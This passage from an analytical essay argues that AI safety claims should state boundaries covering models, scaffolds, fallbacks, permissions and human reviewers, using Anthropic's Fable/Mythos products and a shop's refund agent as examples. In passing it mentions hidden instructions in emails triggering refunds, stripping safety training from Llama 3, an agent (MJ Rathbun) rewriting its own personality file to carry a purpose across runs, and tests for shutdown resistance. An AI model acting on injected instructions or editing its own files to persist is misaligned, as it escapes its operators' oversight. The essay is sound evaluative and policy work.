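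Developers are often more exact about capabilities. A note under the benchmark table on Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* says that, unless otherwise stated, Anthropic's scores are with safeguards on and each model ran at its highest available effort. The table specifies tools for one test and no tools for another. Another note says that each company's score on one cybersecurity test comes from different tasks, which makes those scores a poor basis for ranking the companies. The page does not name the scaffolds or say whether a person could step in, and it refers readers to the system card for methods.

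### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same underlying model and that Fable's stronger safeguards allow it to be open to all users. The company's judgment about who may safely use the same weights therefore differs between the two products.

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The same | The same |
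| Who can use it | Any customer | Organisations that Anthropic approves for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences |
| Safeguards on cybersecurity and biology | Strong | More permissive |
| What happens to flagged questions in most Claude apps | Opus 4.8 answers on cybersecurity, Opus 5 on biology | Safeguards depend on the customer's approved access |
| Score on a test of scientific research by agents | 74.6% | 75.3% |

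The verdicts are consistent because each applies to the weights together with particular safeguards and users. Fable's release doesn't show whether the weights alone are safe for general release, and the restrictions on Mythos suggest that they are not.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping users with misuse, in Mythos 5, and concluded that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This is reasonable for answers that Fable's own model writes, but the Mythos tests don't cover the answers customers receive when a safeguard sends their questions to an Opus model, which has different weights.

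A product's fallback model can produce a large share of its harmful answers. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Suppose a product's main model answers 95,000 of 100,000 requests and gives a harmful answer once in 1,000, while the fallback model answers the other 5,000 and does so once in 100. The main model gives 95 harmful answers and the fallback gives 50. The fallback handles 5% of the requests but gives about a third of the harmful answers, which tests of the main model alone would miss.

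Customers who reach Fable 5.2 through an API have to set up the fallback themselves. If the shop's programmers did so, a flagged email could switch a complaint from Fable to Opus partway through. The shop's agent would then run on two models, and the shop would need to test both with the refund tool.

Anthropic's benchmark table lists some of Mythos 5.2's scores in the Fable 5.2 column, including the 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, the other cybersecurity score and the protein design score. Anthropic labels each of them clearly, so the table shows precisely what the weights can do. But a company that buys Fable for security work can't expect the same results, because Anthropic routes many such requests to a less capable model. Safeguards can also affect unrelated work. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and that Anthropic's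 footnote attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's products show a similar gap. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but that OpenAI blocked exploit creation at launch and limited the product to defensive tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* observes that Google also restricts its most capable cybersecurity configuration to vetted users. It warns business customers that the laboratories deliberately sell products a step behind what they know their models can do.

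A system card can go out of date if the safeguards change, even when the weights stay the same. When Fable 5 returned in July after the export controls, many users thought it had become less intelligent. paddo recounts that an outside tester took only a day to trace this to a classifier that was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, two days after publishing it. Some corrections changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Because the safeguards on AI development work had changed, Anthropic also rewrote its description of them and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running with the old version.

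Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as before. Both could be true if the requests that now get through are harmless ones that the old safeguards blocked by mistake. An outsider would need a sample of those requests and Fable 5.2's answers to check this.

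## Which boundary should each kind of safety claim have to state?

A buyer can read a precise description of a test in a system card and still not know whether the result applies to her own product. To be useful to her, a safety claim needs a boundary that fits what it asserts. A good rule is that the boundary should include anything that could make the claim false and that someone in the claimant's position could foresee.

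Suppose the software company tells the shoe shop that its mailbox agent never pays out more than 100 euros on one order. The model could exceed this limit by splitting a refund in two. The loop could exceed it by repeating a payment request after the connection drops, even though the first request went through. A clerk could exceed it if she has a button that overrides the cap. The boundary should therefore include the model, the loop and the clerk's button. It can leave out the tone of the agent's replies, which doesn't affect how much money leaves the account.

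The rule sometimes favours a narrow boundary. To support the claim that the model's parameters stay the same while the agent runs, an engineer only has to compare the parameter file before and after.

Limiting the boundary to what is foreseeable keeps it from growing without end. The software company need not allow for a thief inside the shop's bank, but it should expect dropped connections, because every online payment system has them. What counts as foreseeable changes over time. Early in 2023, a developer might have been excused for not expecting hobbyists to put its chat model in a loop, but AutoGPT has since made that use foreseeable.

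A claimant can either test a relevant part or state that the claim relies on it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates this with a company called RobotCorp, which builds on Google's Gemini 2.5 agent. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as it has configured it, but not for the underlying model. It lists the agent as supplied, along with the internet and other things, among the elements that its safety case relies on but does not assure. Readers then know to ask Google about the model, and to re-examine RobotCorp's argument if Google changes the model.

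### Six claims and their boundaries

| Claim | Smallest adequate boundary | Who can know the facts | Evidence needed | Changes that end its validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot do X | The model with the best scaffold, tools and fine-tuning that people with access could foreseeably add | The developer, for the model; outside builders often know more about scaffolds | Tests with strong elicitation, and a margin between the results and X | More training, a new tool, longer memory, more computing power per run, release of the parameters |
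| It has no goals of its own | The model, its training process, and any notes it can leave for later runs | The developer, for training; the deployer, for stored notes | Training records, and long test runs with varied prompts, some of which supply no goal | More training, a new lasting memory, a switch to another model |
| It refuses misuse | The model with its filters, fallback models and tools | The developer, for the model and its filters; the system's builder, for the tools | Harmful requests and deliberate attacks, in chat and with tools, counting actions as well as words | A new tool, a changed filter or fallback, fine-tuning, release of the parameters |
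| A human stays in control | The human-AI system, including what people see, how long they have, and what they can stop or undo | The deployer | Trials with the real staff and workload, including planted errors | More cases per person, a faster agent, automatic approval |
| The product is only a tool | The deployed system and the people who start and approve its actions | The system's builder and the deployer | A full list of what it can do without approval, checked against its logs | A new permission, a schedule that starts runs, a setting that skips approval |
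| The law's agent or high-risk rules do not apply | Whatever the legal test counts, which in the EU includes the stated purpose, the marketing and linked modules | The provider, for purpose and marketing; the deployer, for actual use | The legal text, compared with the instructions, advertising and use | A new use, a new advertisement, an amended law, a court ruling |

A claim that a system "cannot" do something is much easier to defend for a product than for a model. The shop's website box cannot pay refunds because nobody has given it a password for the payment service, and an engineer can confirm that in a minute. To claim that the model inside the box cannot plan a fraud, testers must define that ability measurably, try to elicit it, and allow a safety margin. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and not presented as METR's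 recommendation, defines one dangerous level of hacking ability as solving, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A tester could at least find out whether a model had reached that level.

*Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument, meaning an argument that the AI could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands the model. Their doubt applies even more to the claim that a model has "no goals of its own", because no accepted test can establish it and the same behaviour can fit several goals. A developer should therefore report what it observed, such as how often the model resisted a shutdown in 1,000 long runs whose prompts gave it no reason to. The boundary for this claim should include stored notes, because an agent can use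 them to carry a purpose from one run to the next, as MJ Rathbun could by rewriting its own personality file.

A claim about how often a model refuses harmful requests can become outdated very quickly once its developer publishes the parameters. Sun and colleagues cite work by Dmitrii Volkov on removing the safety training from Llama 3 in minutes. The developer can still report a refusal rate, but only for unmodified copies.

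Human control depends on workload as much as on software. A clerk who approves 600 refunds in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. If the shop grows and she has to approve 2,400, she has 12 seconds. The approval button, the agent and the written procedure are unchanged, but a trial run at the lower volume no longer shows that she can catch mistakes.

"Only a tool" has several meanings, so anyone who uses the phrase needs to pick one. In the Amazon case, it meant only that Perplexity's shopping assistant is not a person. For safety, the useful meaning is that a person has to command each action with serious consequences. If users can turn off the step where they approve these actions, the claim is true only while that step is on, and the seller should say so.

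Lawmakers have already chosen which facts can make a legal claim false. A refund agent that isn't high-risk under EU law may still empty the shop's account, so a legal claim can't replace any of the other claims in the table.

### Facts that no single company has

Often no single company can see everything inside the right boundary. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) divides duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers according to principles that include control and foreseeability. By those principles, the AI developer should be responsible for how its model behaves with a typical refund tool, and the shop should be responsible for how many cases it gives its clerk.

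The law firm Orrick's note *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act does not require companies that modify a model to inform its original provider. The provider has to get the information some other way, such as through a contract. The EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced models requires signatories to keep a detailed description of how their model fits into AI systems, but only as far as they are aware of it.

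A developer that cannot see a customer's scaffold can still say what it assumed about scaffolds. If it reports that its tests covered runs of up to one hour with no access to payments, the software company can tell that the results do not cover its refund agent.

### Existing models for the rule

Engineers of self-driving cars already work with stated limits. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer has designed it to drive itself. McDermid and colleagues give road layout, speed limits and weather as examples of such conditions. A developer might argue only that its car is safe on dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 kilometres an hour.

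The conditions have to be specific. McDermid and colleagues consider a car developed for French roads but driven in Germany. Engineers would need to check whether the two countries use different signs, whether shared signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. The safety-case template they reproduce also has a separate branch for showing that the system remains safe outside its defined context, which a car needs because rain can start halfway through a journey.

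The shop could define a similar domain for its agent, such as emails in English about orders under 500 euros, and send everything else to a clerk. Software can check the language and the price, but it can't reliably detect whether a customer is lying or whether an email contains hidden instructions for the agent. A domain limited to "honest emails" would therefore be useless, because the shop couldn't reliably tell which emails to send to the clerk. The shop has to test the agent on dishonest emails and report the results.

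Safety cases for AI use the same idea more broadly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that a case state its assumptions and specify the system's architecture, training, safeguards and the setting in which people will use it. The case should also list which later changes it covers and which would require a new version of the case, and it may have a time limit, such as two years. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* likewise calls for a record of how the system can change during the period the claim covers.

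*Safety Cases* draws the boundary around a "macrosystem" of AI models, ordinary software and people. One example is all of OpenAI's running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for narrowing the model's use. The developer argues that the macrosystem has, for example, less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a stated setting during a stated period. Extending the period requires a new assessment. RobotCorp's case, by contrast, leaves the decision-maker outside the assured system. Writers on safety cases thus agree that a case must state its boundary, but some include people within it and others don't.

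The closest existing rule for general-purpose models is in the European Commission's Code of Practice. Under Measure 7.2, a signatory must explain to the EU's AI Office why the large-scale risks from its model are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A developer might write that its reasoning fails if customers can leave the model running unattended for more than a day. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into systems. It must also report how it elicited the model's abilities and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

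If one of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 comes true, the signatory has to update its report. New tools, further training, more computing power per run and changes in how systems use the model can also require an update. A signatory that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but its interim report must already contain the reasons and the conditions under which they fail. The assumptions about integration can wait for the full report. This is a weakness because customers may connect the model to their accounts on the first day.

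The software company provides a system and not a model, so the Code doesn't ask it for anything comparable about its refund agent.

In a May 2025 white paper for the AI Standards Lab, Ze Shen Chin and Koen Holtman proposed a simpler rule for model providers in general. According to Sun and colleagues, the rule is that the provider of a new model should define in its documentation, in advance and without being asked, exactly where it considers the model to end. Sun and colleagues, who include Chin, endorse the idea. They add that packaging a model with filters and calling the bundle "a model" should not change the provider's legal duties.

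This proposal would make it harder for a company to move the boundary after an accident. If a developer documents a content filter as part of the model, it can't later claim that someone else is responsible for the filter's failure. But a company that chooses its own boundary may still choose a convenient one. Readers would know what "the model" means in a document, and they would still have to check whether that boundary suits the claim.

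### Rewriting one claim

Suppose the software company writes in its brochure, "Our model is a tool, not an agent." But the company sells a system, and that system is an agent under the working definition. The shop also learns nothing about its money from the company's claim.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers two patterns for a better version. A "constrained" claim asserts safety only for stated users, data and tools. An "envelope-constrained" claim adds a way to detect when the system has left its tested limits, and a safe response such as stopping or handing over to a person. The company could combine them as follows (the test results are invented).

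| Item | What the company would state |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 3.2 of our mailbox agent, running on the developer's model release of 1 October 2026. It chooses its own next step and adjusts to results, so it is an agent. |
| Tools | It can look up orders, send replies and request refunds. It has no web access. |
| Permissions | Our code pays only the card used for the order, and at most 100 euros per order in total. A clerk must approve any refund above 50 euros. The agent cannot change these limits or its own instructions. |
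| Run length | A run ends after eight calls to the model or ten minutes. The agent keeps no notes between emails. |
| Tested limits | Emails in English about orders under 500 euros, with no more than 200 approvals per clerk per day. The software passes all other emails to staff, and stops new refunds when the clerk reaches her limit. |
| Test results | In November 2026 we sent 300 emails asking for refunds that were not due. The model requested payment in 9 cases. Our code blocked 6 and the clerk blocked 2. One refund of 40 euros went through. |
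| Relied on but not tested | The payment company's service, and the developer's security for the model. |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the model, instructions, tools, limits or approval procedure, or if the shop finds a kind of fraud that we did not test. |

The test results vary widely with the boundary. The model asked for a wrongful payment in 3% of the test cases. With the payment code included, the rate was 1%, and with the clerk included, it was about 0.3%. A company that published only the lowest figure would hide how much that figure depends on the clerk, who works for the shop.

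The shop can also use the results to estimate its losses. With one failure in 300 tests, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.6%. At that rate, if 40 dishonest customers write each month and every wrongful refund reaches the 100-euro cap, the shop would lose about 64 euros a month on average. This assumes that real cheats are no more skilful than the ones the company imagined, so the shop should compare the estimate with its actual losses.

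The expiry date matters less than the list of changes. METR's example framework also ties lighter tests to events, such as giving the model new tools or letting more teams use it, and to each doubling of effective compute. The date is there for changes that nobody noticed, such as customers gradually learning which stories the agent accepts.

### Objections

Most of the rewritten claim would take even a small company little work, because the company must already know which tools it connected and what limits it set. The 300 tests are also easy to repeat up to the point where the clerk comes in, since a dummy payment service can record automatically whether the agent asked for money. The Code of Practice is a precedent for keeping the burden proportionate. It lets small and medium-sized signatories report in less detail, and it doesn't require any signatory to repeat earlier assessments that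 are still appropriate.

Testing people is more expensive. To learn whether the clerk catches mistakes, the shop has to mix planted errors into her normal work and repeat the trial when the workload changes. Thorough elicitation of an advanced model is also costly. The objection is therefore a good reason for a company that can't pay for the evidence to make fewer or weaker claims, but not to leave out the boundary, since the company can say at no cost that it hasn't tested human oversight.

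Developers don't have to test every scaffold that customers might build, which they could object is impossible. The claim can name a class of setups, and the developer can test the best examples it can find and leave a margin. A developer that controls access can also enforce some of the limits, for example by capping the length of a run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* accepts that the scope of a case for a general-purpose system will tend to be broad, and suggests that developers may have to narrow it as assurance gets harder.

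That answer fails for an unconditional claim that a model with public parameters can never do something dangerous. The developer can't recall copies of the model, or limit what people add to it or how long they work on it. A wide margin may still make the claim reasonable for some time. Otherwise, the objection holds, and the developer should report what it tested rather than conclude that the model "cannot" do the task.

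Trade secrecy is a weaker objection. The software company can disclose that its agent has three tools and eight calls per run without publishing its prompts or code. Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office gets the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, while any published summary may leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken the safeguards. It is sensible to withhold the exact rules of a fraud filter, because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection.

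But the shop, which isn't a regulator, needs more than a public summary to connect its payment account safely, and the Code requires a summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The seller could solve most of this problem with a confidential annex to the sales contract. It may have good reason to keep how a part works secret from the public, but that doesn't justify hiding from a buyer that the part exists, what it is allowed to do or when the tests expire.

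The most serious objection is that companies will write bounded claims that protect only themselves. A lawyer could promise that the agent is safe "with honest customers, trained staff and correctly configured software", and then blame any loss on a breach of those conditions. The foreseeability rule excludes this wording, because a refund agent will obviously receive dishonest emails. It would also help to require that the buyer can check each condition before something goes wrong, and that the company says what the product does when a condition fails.

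The company should also report how much normal use its claim covers. If 250 of the shop's 1,000 monthly emails are in other languages or concern expensive orders, the rewritten claim covers the other 75%. A claim that covers only 5% of normal use may be true, but it doesn't justify advertising the product as safe. The four signs of strategic boundary-drawing are useful here too, especially when the advertisement covers far more than the tested limits.

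Even with these requirements, the objection partly stands, because writing down a boundary does not enforce it. Each company's claim can also be accurate without anyone having tested the combined system. The AI developer may assume that its customers test the model with their own tools, while the software company assumes that the model resists hidden instructions and the shop assumes that both have checked everything. Sun and colleagues accept that companies may divide responsibilities by contract as long as an identifiable party holds each one. The shop can apply the same idea to evidence by checking whether another supplier has tested whatever one supplier relies on but has not tested. If nobody has tested whether hidden instructions in an email can trigger a refund, the shop should have that test done before it gives the agent the payment password.
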